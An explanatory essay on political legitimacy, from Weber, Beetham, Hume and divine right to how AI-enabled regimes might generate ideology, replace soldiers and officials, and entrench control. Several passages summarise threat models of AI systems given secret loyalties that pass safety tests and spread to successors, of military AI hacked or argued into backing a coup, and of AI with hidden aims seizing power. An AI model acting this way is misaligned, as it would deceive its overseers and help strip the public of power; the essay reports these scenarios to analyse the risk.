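# How AI-enabled regimes might manufacture legitimacy and entrench control

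## What is political legitimacy, and how can a regime manufacture it?

Political legitimacy is the belief, among the people a government rules or among those who carry out its orders, that it has a right to their obedience. Legitimation is what a regime does to produce that belief. It may crown a king in a cathedral, hold an election it cannot lose, or teach schoolchildren a particular history of the nation. Priests, teachers and journalists have traditionally done most of this work, and AI systems can now do some of it. An AI-enabled regime is a government or small ruling group whose hold on power rests substantially on AI systems it controls. Such a regime could use those systems to write its doctrine or answer its doubters. How much legitimacy this would produce depends on what legitimacy consists of, which social scientists have disagreed about for a century.

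The word "legitimacy" has a factual sense and a moral one. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025), a philosophical essay, opens with a question about each: "Why do people put up with others' power over them? And should they?" Philosophers have mostly worked on the second question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) surveys their answers. John Locke, for instance, required the consent of the governed, while Thomas Hobbes thought a sovereign legitimate as long as it protected its subjects. The first question is a factual one about what people believe and fear. A tyrant who fails every moral test still has a great deal of legitimacy in the factual sense if nearly all his subjects think God appointed him. Legitimacy in this sense helps explain why some regimes last.

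Legitimacy is also different from popularity. *Political Legitimacy in Historical Political Economy* (Greif and Rubin, 2022) compares two American presidents. James Buchanan was among the least effective in the country's history, yet most of the population regarded him as the rightful president. Many Southern Democrats thought Abraham Lincoln illegitimate, even though he was among the most effective. People may obey an effective government because they benefit from obeying, but a legitimate government can get obedience even when obeying leaves people worse off, as with a tax or a call to military service.

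### Belief, justification and consent

In *Politics as a Vocation*, Max Weber (1919) sorted legitimate rule into three types according to why people accept it. People obey traditional authority, such as that of a patriarch or hereditary prince, because of long-standing custom. They obey charismatic authority because they are devoted to one person's apparent gifts, such as revelation or heroism, and Weber's examples range from prophets to party leaders. They obey legal authority, which later writers usually call legal-rational, because valid rules created an office and define its powers. A tax inspector, for example, has this authority only while in the job. Weber added that pure cases are rare. A king who swears to uphold a constitution, for instance, draws on both custom and law.

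Weber thought that people obey partly because they believe a ruler is legitimate, but also because they fear the ruler's vengeance or hope for a reward. The ruler's staff of officials and soldiers receive pay and social honour, and Weber called the fear of losing these the "final and decisive basis" of their solidarity with the ruler. A regime therefore has to satisfy its staff as well as the wider population.

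In *The Legitimation of Power*, the political theorist David Beetham (1991) called Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster". He argued that social scientists who define legitimacy as just a belief in legitimacy can record that belief but cannot explain why people lose it, and tend to treat it as a product of good publicity. Taken to its conclusion, this view implies that the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because of poor public relations rather than any fault in how they ruled.

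Beetham argues instead that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs. His example is Britain's first-past-the-post electoral system, which was producing results further and further from the share of votes cast. The British still believed in representation, but the system was increasingly at odds with that belief, so on Beetham's account it was losing legitimacy before people publicly said so.

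Beetham set three conditions for full legitimacy. First, the ruler must gain and use power according to established rules, which rules out a coup. Second, rulers and ruled must share beliefs that justify those rules, about where authority comes from, what qualifies a person to hold it and what common interest it serves. Hereditary rule fails this test in a society that no longer thinks birth confers superior qualities. Third, at least the most important subordinates must show their consent in public, for example by swearing an oath, voting or joining an acclamation. Such acts count even when people perform them out of self-interest, because they commit the people who perform them and give the ruler evidence of consent to show everyone else. He reserved the word "legitimation" for these acts and did not apply it to propaganda. Researchers who study autocracies generally use it more widely,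 for everything a regime does to win support.

Beetham's disagreement with Weber is narrower than his language suggests. Beetham conceded that a defender of Weber could point to the reasons people have for their beliefs, which Weber himself studied. But the objection matters a good deal for anyone who wants to manufacture legitimacy. A regime cannot just announce that it deserves obedience, because the claim has to connect with standards its subjects already hold. It can meet those standards, pretend to meet them, or try over a longer period to change them. People can check a pretence against their daily experience, such as whether there is bread in the shops. Changing the standards avoids that problem, but it requires replacing ideas that people learned from parents and neighbours as well as from the state.

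### Legitimation, repression and co-optation

Belief is only one of the things that keep an autocracy in power. *The three pillars of stability* (Gerschewski, 2013) reviewed research on autocracies since the 1930s and reduced its explanations of their stability to three, each with a different target.

| Pillar | Whom it targets | What it does | Why they go along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimation | Ordinary citizens | Wins active support, or at least toleration | They think the regime rightful, or acquiesce |
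| Repression | Opponents | Raises the cost of organising, by violence, surveillance or the denial of jobs | Fear |
| Co-optation | Military, business and other elites | Ties them to the ruler through parties, parliaments, patronage or corruption | Self-interest |

Legitimation draws on two kinds of support. People give specific support in return for what the regime delivers, such as growth, order and schools. They give diffuse support because of what the regime is or represents, and this can come from ideology, religion, nationalism, a leader's charisma or an outside threat. Gerschewski thinks autocracies depend on performance more than outsiders assume, because few can keep a utopian ideology going and shut out foreign influence for long. The East German government came under pressure in the 1970s to deliver more than promises, and citizens grew disenchanted as the gap between official claims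 and ordinary life widened.

The V-Dem Institute, which compiles data on political systems, sorts governments' claims to legitimacy into four types. El-Menshawy's *Why autocrats' strategies of legitimation are worth studying* lists them as ideological, personalist, rational-legal and performance-based. Personalist and rational-legal claims correspond roughly to Weber's charisma and legality, but his scheme has no counterpart to performance.

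One pillar can partly replace another. Greif and Rubin treat coercion and legitimacy as substitutes. A threat works only if it is credible, so a ruler has to pay for police, prisons and inspectors even when nobody disobeys. The ruler can spend less on these if subjects feel obliged to obey. Such subjects are also more likely to keep obeying during an invasion, when a threat of future punishment carries little weight. Coercion can also replace legitimacy. Beetham observed that power does not necessarily collapse when legitimacy erodes, but the regime then needs far more extensive coercion and has no other defence. Eastern Europe's communist governments lost that defence once Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would not intervene. Co-optation can replace some of both. A general with a lucrative contract can be loyal without believing in the regime, and an opposition movement that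 cannot recruit generals needs less policing.

Gerschewski himself argues mainly that the pillars reinforce one another. Elites are easier to win over when the public accepts the regime, and elites who have been won over do not lead rival movements. The link between legitimation and repression is weak, because violence against opponents can destroy the public support that made violence unnecessary. He expects two combinations to be stable. One joins strong ideology to harsh repression and a ruling party, and the other joins economic performance to subtler repression and informal patronage. He illustrated these hypotheses with cases but did not test them.

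The two views are compatible if we distinguish a single act of obedience from maintaining a whole regime. A ruler gets the same tax whether a person pays out of fear or conviction. But taxing a whole country through fear requires many collectors, and someone has to frighten, pay or convince them too.

### Who can confirm a ruler's claim

Most of this does not explain how people first come to believe in someone's right to rule. Greif and Rubin offer the following account.

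Every society has a legitimacy principle, meaning shared beliefs about what entitles someone to rule. In many monarchies it favours the late king's eldest son, and in a democracy it favours the winner of a fair election. No ruler can change the principle quickly. Each ruler starts with some legitimacy, which depends on how well he or she fits the principle, and with some money and force. If the ruler's legitimacy and resources together secure enough obedience, he or she can govern alone.

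A ruler without enough legitimacy looks for a legitimating agent, a person or body whose endorsement makes people more willing to accept the ruler. Clergy, parliaments, bureaucrats and military elites have all filled this role. The agent has to be fairly independent, because people learn nothing from the praise of someone who depends on the ruler. Condemnation from such a person can do great damage, though, because everyone knows how much the speaker stands to lose.

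The ruler then bargains with the agent, offering a say in policy in exchange for endorsement, resources or both. Nothing obliges the ruler to keep the promise afterwards, but an endorsement gives the ruler some reason to do so, because the agent can withdraw it but can't take back money already handed over.

The endorsement is usually made in public, at a coronation or an inauguration for example, and the publicity itself matters. Greif and Rubin point out that most people need not believe a ruler is legitimate, as long as they think others do. Suppose that in a town of a hundred, thirty people accept the new king and seventy do not, but each of the seventy thinks almost everyone else does. All hundred may kneel. A public ceremony creates this expectation far better than a hundred private letters could, because everyone watches it and knows that everyone else is watching.

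When a ruler asks an agent for endorsement, the ruler shows the public that this agent's opinion counts, so the agent can demand more later. Greif and Rubin therefore predict that rulers with a weak claim to rule or little money will accept a powerful agent and its demands, as England's Tudor monarchs did with Parliament, while rulers who are already secure will prefer a weak agent or none. Mao Zedong had the prestige of a successful revolution and did not need to bargain with strong agents. His successors lacked that prestige and had to cooperate with educated people who held local power.

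Under this scheme, an AI-enabled regime faces a trade-off. A ruler who owns an AI system need not share control of policy with it, and so gives up almost nothing for its endorsements. But ownership also puts the system in the sidekick's position. If people know that the government controls a chatbot, its praise of the government should persuade few of them. The praise could persuade more people if they took the chatbot for a neutral reference work.

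### What an AI-enabled regime could produce

A regime might use AI to make or manage three sorts of material. The first is generated ideology, which is a political doctrine, or the material that spreads it, written largely by AI. A ministry might give a language model one page on the leader's aims and ask for a philosophical treatise, a school textbook and several thousand social media posts. Human writers produced the nearest precedents. North Korea still had a limited range of competing worldviews in the 1950s, but the state doctrine of Juche, which first appeared in public in 1955, soon displaced them. Gerschewski suggests that Juche spread partly because each new believer made the next one easier to persuade.

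In a curated religion, the state chooses the clergy or selects and edits the texts or guidance. England's Stuart kings sought something like it when they pressed for uniformity in a national church headed by the crown and its bishops. A modern version might be an official app that answers believers' questions using only commentaries a ministry has approved.

An official narrative is the account of events, history and leaders that a government promotes as true. El-Menshawy describes how Ethiopia's government under Meles Zenawi presented a large dam on the Nile as part of an African renaissance. Later governments inherited this narrative, and Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed combined it with his own message of national unity.

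Producing this material does not guarantee that it works. Much of what autocracies put out is hard propaganda, which is crude and heavy-handed and convinces few people, rather than soft propaganda, which is subtle or entertaining. At the other extreme from unconvincing propaganda is lock-in, in which a regime or its values become very hard to change for a very long time.

All three use language models, AI systems that generate text and form the basis of chatbots. In the first stage of building one, developers have the model predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of books, web pages and other writing. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the model's internal settings to make the correct continuation more likely. By the end of this stage, the model can continue almost any kind of document, including a government's propaganda and a dissident's reply to it.

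The next stage is post-training, in which developers show the model examples of good answers and then reward it for answers that human raters or other AI systems score highly. This shapes how the model answers. At this stage, developers also add many of its guardrails, which are rules that make an AI system decline or deflect certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon.

Finally, a company or government deploys the model inside a product, perhaps a search engine or a tutoring app. The operator usually adds standing instructions that users do not see, and may add a separate filter that blocks some questions or replies. A government can intervene at any of these points. A chatbot may refuse to discuss a massacre because its training text hardly mentioned it, because raters marked down frank answers, or because a filter caught the question, and the evasion looks the same to the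 user in each case.

### Measuring belief under autocracy

To judge whether any of this succeeds, researchers need to know what people think, but they cannot simply ask people in an autocracy, who may engage in preference falsification. This means responding to social or state pressure by publicly expressing a political view one does not hold. The term comes from the economist Timur Kuran, who used it to explain why revolts can take everyone by surprise. Beetham's public acts of consent, such as voting or cheering, are also weak evidence of what people think where refusing is dangerous.

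Gerschewski lists some indirect ways to measure legitimacy. Researchers can count protests, but protests show only a lack of support, and harsh enough policing prevents them whatever people think. Researchers can also rely on country experts, or compare a regime's promises with actual conditions.

A list experiment tries to recover honest answers from the survey itself. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, in *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?*, explain the method with a survey they ran in Russia in January 2015. They divided about 1,600 people at random into two groups. One group saw the names of three politicians. The other saw the same three names and Vladimir Putin's. Everyone said how many of the politicians they supported, without saying which. The average was 1.11 in the group with three names and 1.92 in the group with four. Because chance alone decided who saw which list, Putin's name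 should account for the difference:

1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81

When asked indirectly, so that interviewers could not tell who most of his supporters were, about 81 percent of respondents supported Putin. When asked directly, 86 percent said they did. The five-point gap was within the margin of error and gave little sign that people were lying.

The list method doesn't fully hide people's answers, since someone who supports nobody on the list has to answer "none", which reveals their view. Frye and colleagues found a less obvious fault in 2015, when they ran the same test on the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro, about whom Russians had no evident reason to lie. His support was nine points lower than when they asked directly, and the gap was larger in later surveys. In June 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 84 percent of Russians expressed support for Putin when asked directly, compared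 with an estimated 63 percent using the list method. Fear may not explain all of this gap, because Castro's support also fell, from 54 percent to 40. People seem to undercount when a list gets longer. Subtracting Castro's gap of 14 points from Putin's 21 leaves seven, too few to distinguish from chance in surveys of this size. Frye and colleagues tentatively concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls indicated.

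Their result complicates the evidence from China. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* reports that support for the ruling Communist Party exceeds 90 percent when interviewers ask directly but lies between 50 and 70 percent in list experiments. The paper attributes the difference to fear of repression and treats even the list-experiment figures as an upper bound on support. Yet in Russia the gap for Castro reached 31 points with one version of the list, so undercounting alone could produce the smaller Chinese gaps, though the larger ones are harder to explain this way. The share of Chinese citizens who sincerely support the party is therefore uncertain by tens of percentage points.

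List experiments are more reliable when researchers use them to compare two groups who both receive them, because undercounting should affect both about equally. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues did this in Russia. When they gave some Russians information that made Putin look less popular, support for him fell, both in direct answers and in the list experiment. Some people apparently changed their minds, not just what they said aloud. This is close to the mechanism in Greif and Rubin's scheme, in which people's beliefs about what others believe help keep a ruler in power, and it gives a regime good reason to manage its published approval ratings even if its own leaders don't trust them.

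## Would a ruler with AI soldiers and officials still need people's belief?

The philosopher David Hume found it surprising that a few people can govern so many. In "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741), he argued that the governed always have force on their side, so their governors have only opinion to support them. Hume thought this was true of despots too. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his guards by their opinion.

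Hume divided "opinion" into opinion of interest, roughly the sense that people gain from the government they have, and opinion of right, the belief that the ruler is entitled to rule. Only the second is legitimacy. A guard who serves because he expects good pay may have no view on whether the emperor is entitled to rule. So Hume's argument shows that a ruler needs some armed people to cooperate, and that they will do so only if they see a reason to, but not that they must think the ruler rightful.

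Opinion also limited what rulers could do. In "Of the Origin of Government", Hume observed that the sultan could take any individual's life or fortune but could not impose new taxes, while a French king could tax as he pleased but would have found it dangerous to go after individuals' lives and fortunes. He reasoned that a power founded on opinion cannot overturn other opinions that are just as deeply rooted, and he thought religion especially hard to overturn. A ruler who could replace the guards with machines might escape these limits as well.

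### Did rulers ever need legitimacy?

Some political scientists think legitimacy explained little even when every soldier was human. In the 1980s, Adam Przeworski argued that an organised alternative threatens an authoritarian regime, but a loss of legitimacy alone does not. People can despise a government for decades and still obey it, because they are powerless individually and no group can replace it.

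Marquez (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy*, argues that explanations based on legitimacy conceal very different, and often inconsistent, accounts of why people obey. A historian who writes that a regime fell because it lost legitimacy could mean that soldiers thought their orders were unlawful, or that citizens stopped expecting their neighbours to obey. Marquez wants social scientists to drop the word and describe the particular mechanism.

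*Aztec Legitimacy*, a blog post by Farley (2013), reproduces a passage that Marquez had discussed from the Florentine Codex, a sixteenth-century account of the customs of the Mexica of central Mexico. In a speech urging a new ruler to behave well, the Mexica told him that once they had selected him he was "already our lord, our executioner and our enemy". They obeyed a man they feared, but they also called him their lord, so they may have accepted his right to command while dreading how he would use it. The passage is better evidence against equating legitimacy with approval than against the idea of legitimacy itself.

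Przeworski's argument is incomplete because people's ability to organise an alternative depends partly on what they believe about one another. The seventy townspeople in the earlier example, who knelt to a king they rejected, are unlikely to form an opposition while each thinks the others accept him.

Marquez's advice to separate the mechanisms is still useful because AI would affect some more than others. For example, AI could remove a ruler's need for willing soldiers without convincing any citizens that the ruler has a right to rule.

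### Replacing soldiers and officials

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could end the dependence Hume described. Even dictators currently need soldiers to supply force, civil servants to carry out decisions and a large workforce to produce wealth, and any of these people can refuse. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts have been rare in mature democracies. Forethought attributes this to soldiers in those countries being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to be loyal too.

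The report is about AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. In April 2025, Forethought considered these abilities far beyond existing AI but plausible within five or ten years. It described several ways a small group could use them to take power.

The simplest approach is for a leader to insist that AI soldiers be personally loyal to them. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a credible reason to demand that military robots obey presidential orders. During a crisis, the armed forces might deploy the robots before anyone has settled whether they should obey the law or the president when the two conflict. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

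The head of an AI company could proceed more quietly by making its systems secretly loyal to him or her. These systems would behave normally in safety tests while designing their successors to have the same loyalty, until systems with that loyalty were running an army's weapons. A few people could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to hack the army's machines, or to design and build weapons in secret. Building a private army has always taken many workers a long time, and some of them would have talked.

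Coup plotters would not need to automate the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Once in power, the ruler could use AI to replace striking workers and even the allies who had helped with the coup.

All this is a forecast, based on invented scenarios and the history of ordinary coups. It also assumes that the machines obey. Forethought thinks the risk exists even if they don't, because AI systems with hidden aims might help someone seize power and later take it for themselves. A ruler who replaced human guards with such machines would still risk a rebellion.

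### Replacing taxpayers and workers

Rulers have also needed people to produce wealth. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this need has kept governments responsive, perhaps more than elections have. States wanted skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers, so they built schools and extended political rights. Autocracies had the same incentive, and in South Korea and Taiwan, investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy two generations later.

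If AI came to do most of the work, governments could raise much of their revenue from AI profits and would have less reason to look after their citizens. This could happen without anyone plotting a coup, because governments that automate their armies and administration gain an advantage over rivals that don't, which puts each under pressure to automate. Citizens might still vote, but AI systems would draft and interpret the laws, and politicians might understand little of them. The power citizens lose would not necessarily pass to a ruler, because human leaders could lose control too.

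Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this future to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies. A rentier state, which lives mainly on income from such a resource, earns nothing extra by educating its people. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because it will not run out and could replace people in the army and bureaucracy as well as in the economy. They suggest watching where governments get their money. On average, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5 percent of their revenue from corporate taxes in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

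However, rentier states have a mixed record. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman's sultan expanded public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), which uses the rentier argument to support a tax on AI, therefore overstates its case by including Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

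Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt. Norway avoided the resource curse because it already had a stable democracy and a competent bureaucracy when it found oil. Income that doesn't come from citizens doesn't seem to fully determine how a government treats them.

Drago and Laine reply that AI would weaken the threat of revolt, because surveillance could detect nearly every plot and cheap armed drones could defeat an uprising. They add that a ruler who had bought off the public could always go back to repression. But the first part of this reply relies on an automated security force, so the economic argument depends on the military one. A ruler with AI revenue and human soldiers would be in much the same position as the sultan of Oman, whereas no ruler has yet had both AI revenue and AI soldiers.

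### What belief saves a ruler

A ruler who could force everyone to obey might still prefer to avoid the expense. Kulveit and colleagues note that basic functions such as tax collection rely on widespread voluntary compliance. A simple model, in which all the numbers are invented, illustrates how much that compliance is worth and how AI might change its value.

Suppose a ruler governs ten million people. A share of them, *w*, comply willingly because they think the ruler rightful. Making each of the others comply costs *c* dollars a year. The yearly bill is then:

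10,000,000 × (1 − *w*) × *c*

Suppose a country has ten million people, and ordinary policing costs $1,000 a year for each unwilling person. If half the population complies willingly, enforcement costs the ruler $5 billion a year. If 90 percent comply willingly, it costs $1 billion, so the additional belief saves the ruler $4 billion a year. The table repeats the calculation for cheaper enforcement.

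| Enforcement | Cost per unwilling person | Bill if 50% are willing | Bill if 90% are willing | Saving from belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human police | $1,000 | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Human police using AI | $100 | $500 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| Machines only | $10 | $50 million | $10 million | $40 million |

Suppose a propaganda ministry could raise willing compliance from 50 to 90 percent for $200 million a year. It would save the first ruler a lot of money and the second ruler some, but the third would lose money on it. The ministry would win over four million people at $50 each, so it breaks even when enforcement costs $50 per person. Forethought cites an estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run in early 2025, and that mass production could bring this below $1. If policing costs fell in the same proportion, the original $1,000 would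 drop to about $55 or less, close to the break-even point.

But AI would also make propaganda cheaper. If the ministry's budget fell from $200 million to $20 million, the ministry would pay for itself even in the last row. Cheaper enforcement makes each believer worth less to the ruler, but the ruler may still fund propaganda if the cost of persuading each person falls as fast.

So far, the police in the model have obeyed automatically. If they are human, the ruler has to persuade them to obey. Suppose that, in the first row, one officer costs $100,000 a year and controls a hundred unwilling people. The ruler needs 50,000 officers if half the population is unwilling, and loses control of a hundred people whenever an officer stops obeying. Keeping one officer loyal is therefore worth as much as winning over a hundred civilians.

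In the second row, a hypothetical officer with drones and cameras costs $1 million a year and controls 10,000 people. Five hundred officers are enough, and each one's loyalty is worth as much to the ruler as the willing compliance of 10,000 civilians. Partial automation in this model makes the public's belief less valuable and the remaining staff's belief more valuable. A ruler could pay 500 people extremely well and depend on what Hume called opinion of interest. But a rival might offer more, so it would help if the officers also believed the ruler had a right to rule. In the last row there are no officers to persuade, though someone still has to control the machines.

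The model treats unwilling people as isolated individuals but, as Przeworski argued, a thousand people who organise are much harder to control than a thousand who grumble at home. AI surveillance could also reduce this added difficulty if it let the state break up opposition before it grew. The model also leaves out vanity, since some rulers want people to believe in them whether or not it saves money.

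### The people who would still matter

The last row of the table may be a long way off, and until then a ruler still needs human officers to go along. Forethought points out that coups often succeed by seeming inevitable, since few officers want to resist a side that has already won. In one of its scenarios, most of a country's military personnel take advice from the same AI system. The plotters hack it and use it to tell all of them at once that the coup has broad support in the armed forces. The officers only have to believe for a few hours that their colleagues accept the new government, even if none of them thinks it is legitimate. That is much easier to arrange than a lasting change of mind.

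Engineers at AI companies could be the modern equivalent of Hume's guards. Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, because it took so much technical work. A chief executive who tried would have needed staff to approve, or at least keep quiet. Engineers' influence may not last, because a company needs fewer people to build the next system as AI takes over the research. Eventually, only a handful of executives might have full access to it.

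A ruler might also need to reassure allies. Control of the AI might at first be divided among politicians, generals and company heads, who would have good reason to stop any one person from taking sole command, since that person would no longer need the rest. A recognised title or an agreed rule of succession might reassure them by showing whom the others would support and on what terms. But, as noted earlier in the discussion of legitimating agents, nothing obliges a ruler to keep such a bargain afterwards. Allies who fear betrayal might demand a share of the controls instead of a promise.

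Winning over foreign governments is probably a weaker reason to seek legitimacy. A regime that imports computer chips or exports minerals needs other countries to trade with it, and diplomatic recognition helps. But governments often do business with regimes they consider illegitimate when it suits them. Forethought suggests that a successful coup in the country leading in AI could eventually give the coup's leaders control over the rest of the world, and they would then have little need for recognition.

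### Convincing the machines

A ruler might also have to appear legitimate to the AI systems themselves. Forethought recommends that developers train these systems to refuse to help with coups. A system trained this way must be able to tell a lawful order from an unlawful one, which could be hardest when it matters most. In a constitutional crisis, for example, a president and a supreme court may each insist that the law supports them.

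Forethought warns that military leaders could use AI to craft justifications that lead military systems to support a coup. They might present a declaration of emergency or a ruling from a friendly judge. This legitimation would be aimed at a machine and could work without convincing any citizens. It might also be easier in one respect than persuading people, since a medieval claimant had to win over barons one at a time, while an argument that works on one copy of an AI system will probably work on the others.

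Developers could instead train the systems to defer to a court or committee, but Forethought objects that the committee could then seize power itself. Courts don't have that option today, because if a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of parliament and government, the army would be unlikely to support it. Replacing soldiers with AI would remove the restraint that their opinions place on the court.

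In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised not to allow uses such as mass surveillance, manipulation or "eroding participation in civic processes". This would rule out much of what an AI-enabled regime might want. But a company's promise about what it will permit is a different kind of safeguard from a model that refuses an illegitimate order by its own judgement.

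OpenAI does not train its models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society. *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that doing so would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This reasoning has some force here, since a company that taught its models which governments deserve obedience would itself become a powerful source of legitimacy. But a model with less discretion over which instructions to obey is also less able to refuse a ruler who controls those instructions.

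OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Models are supposed to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining under human oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Faithfulness to human intent does not by itself determine whose intent a model should follow when two people claim the same office.

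Such rules also bind only the developer that adopts them. A government that trained its own systems, or took over a company that had them, could leave the rules out. It would then not have to justify its orders to the systems, but it would still need engineers willing to retrain them.

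## How did the divine right of kings secure obedience, and why did it fail?

The kings of early modern Europe depended on nobles, officials and soldiers who could refuse their orders, and on clergy who could encourage everyone else to refuse. The doctrine of the divine right of kings made refusal a sin, because it held that a king receives his authority from God and answers to God alone. Medieval Christians had also traced royal power to God, but many thought the Church could judge whether a king was keeping God's law, and popes sometimes excommunicated kings. The full doctrine developed after the Reformation, when the pope lost much of his authority over rulers.

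### The argument

James VI of Scotland, who later also became James I of England, set out the doctrine in *The Trew Law of Free Monarchies* (1598). He hoped to arm readers against anyone who praised past rebellions. His main argument has four steps:

1. God appoints kings as his lieutenants on earth.
2. Only God, who appoints a king, may judge or remove him.
3. Subjects therefore may not judge or remove a king, however badly he rules.
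4. Subjects who rebel take over a judgement that belongs to God, which is a sin.

Opponents attacked the second step by arguing that a king makes a contract with his people at his coronation, and that they owe him nothing once he breaks it. James denied that kings made such a contract, but he thought it would not help the rebels even if they did. He argued that a contract lapses in law only after a judge has found that one side broke it, and that nobody may judge their own case. Since the king was one party and the whole people were the other, only God could judge between them. This argument assumes that no human court stands above both parties, but a Catholic might have named the pope as judge, and an English lawyer might have named Parliament.

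James also argued that people had consented to bad kings in advance. In the First Book of Samuel, the Israelites ask for a king, and the prophet Samuel tells them that a king will take their sons, their fields and a tenth of their crops. They ask for one anyway. James read this apparent warning against monarchy as a statement of terms. The people had accepted them knowing the worst, so they could not later withdraw. He also made the practical argument that even a tyrant keeps some order, whereas without a king nothing is unlawful.

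The English royalist Robert Filmer argued in *Patriarcha*, written around 1640 and published in 1680, that a king's authority did not depend on his subjects' consent. In his account, God gave Adam a father's power over his children, and this power descended to Adam's heirs. Kings either are the heirs of the first fathers or count as their heirs. Filmer reasoned that because everyone is born under a father's authority, no people was ever free to choose its government, and none had given a king power that it could take back.

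Louis XIV's heir learned a Catholic version of divine right from his tutor, Bishop Jacques-Bénigne Bossuet. In *The Nature and Properties of Royal Authority*, Bossuet called royal authority sacred, paternal, absolute and subject to reason. He reasoned that because it is sacred, an attack on the king is sacrilege. He insisted that absolute rule is not arbitrary rule. In his view, a king ought to keep the laws, but nobody may punish him if he doesn't.

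### What the doctrine gave a ruler

Divine right let a king claim obedience even when he ruled badly, whereas a king who based his claim on peace and good harvests would have a weaker one after a famine. James conceded that a wicked king is a curse, but he thought God sends one to punish a people's sins, and that they may respond only with patience, prayer and better behaviour. Misrule therefore gave subjects a reason to repent rather than rebel. Bossuet, following Saint Paul, told them to obey from conscience as well as fear, which helped governments that had few officials to enforce obedience.

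The doctrine also offered kings a way to avoid bargaining with those who could confer legitimacy. James I held that the heir becomes king the moment the old king dies, by birth and not by coronation. If so, no bishop or parliament makes a king, so none can demand favours in return. In 1610 he told Parliament that kings were "accountable to none but God only".

James thought a good king would follow the law even though he stood above it, and he warned that God would punish bad kings more harshly than other wrongdoers. But that threat could restrain only a king who feared God.

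### Who was the king, and who spoke for God?

A subject who accepted the divine right of kings still had to know which claimant God had appointed. Filmer made this problem worse by writing that whoever holds supreme power has a father's authority, even if he usurped it. By that reasoning, subjects owed a successful usurper the same obedience they had owed the king he overthrew.

In his *First Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke mocked Filmer's idea of fatherhood as a "domineering phantom" that gave unlimited power to whoever could catch it. He also complained that Filmer had quoted only half of the commandment to honour one's father and mother. Filmer left out the mother, whose equal claim to obedience undermines the case for a single ruler.

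Locke's more damaging objection was that nobody knows who Adam's heir is. If God gave power to that heir alone, Locke argued, then it is sacrilege for anyone else to be king, just as it was sacrilege among the Jews for anyone outside Aaron's family to be a priest. Practically every king would therefore be a usurper. Filmer could avoid this by accepting that holding the throne is enough to make a king legitimate, but then his doctrine would stop protecting a king once a rival took the throne.

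James's version was clearer, since it relied on descent from the last king. But he also allowed that God might use rebels to punish a bad king, even though rebellion was a sin. This left subjects unsure what to do after a successful rebellion. When William of Orange replaced James II in 1689, clergy who had preached obedience to God's chosen king were divided. Several hundred gave up their posts rather than swear allegiance to William. Many others swore, and some of them argued that providence had given him the crown.

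Subjects also had to decide who could speak for God. In 1570 Pope Pius V declared that Elizabeth I had lost her right to the English throne and forbade her subjects to obey her. English Catholics then had opposite orders from a pope and a queen who both claimed God's authority.

Under China's Mandate of Heaven, events could settle who should rule. The Zhou kings overthrew the Shang dynasty in about 1046 BC and claimed that Heaven had withdrawn its mandate from a cruel Shang king and given it to them. Later writers took floods, famines and revolts as signs that a ruler was losing the mandate, and a rebel who won could say he had received it. James rejected this kind of reasoning, pointing out that the Philistines had often defeated God's own people, so victory could not prove that a cause was just.

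China's mandate of heaven protected an emperor less than divine right protected a king, because it could justify his overthrow. Each new dynasty still had good reason to keep the idea, since it justified the dynasty's own seizure of power. The idea lasted almost three thousand years, until the last emperor abdicated in 1912, but no dynasty after the Han, which fell in AD 220, held the throne for much more than three centuries.

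### Making God's choice visible

Ordinary subjects could not check that God had appointed their king, so kings staged the appointment at their coronations. A bishop anointed the king with holy oil, much as he would anoint a new bishop. French kings used oil from a flask that, according to legend, had come down from heaven for the baptism of Clovis, the first Catholic king of the Franks. English kings later used oil that the Virgin Mary had reputedly given to Archbishop Thomas Becket.

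Rulers with weak claims had the most to gain from these ceremonies. Pepin the Short, the first Frankish king to be anointed, had displaced the previous dynasty. Henry IV, the first English king to use Becket's oil, had taken the crown from Richard II in 1399. Greif and Rubin found that in English coronations since 1066, adult sons of the previous monarch waited 242 days on average, while other heirs waited 84. If power were all that mattered, heirs with weak claims would have had no special reason to hurry. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because many things affect the date of a coronation.

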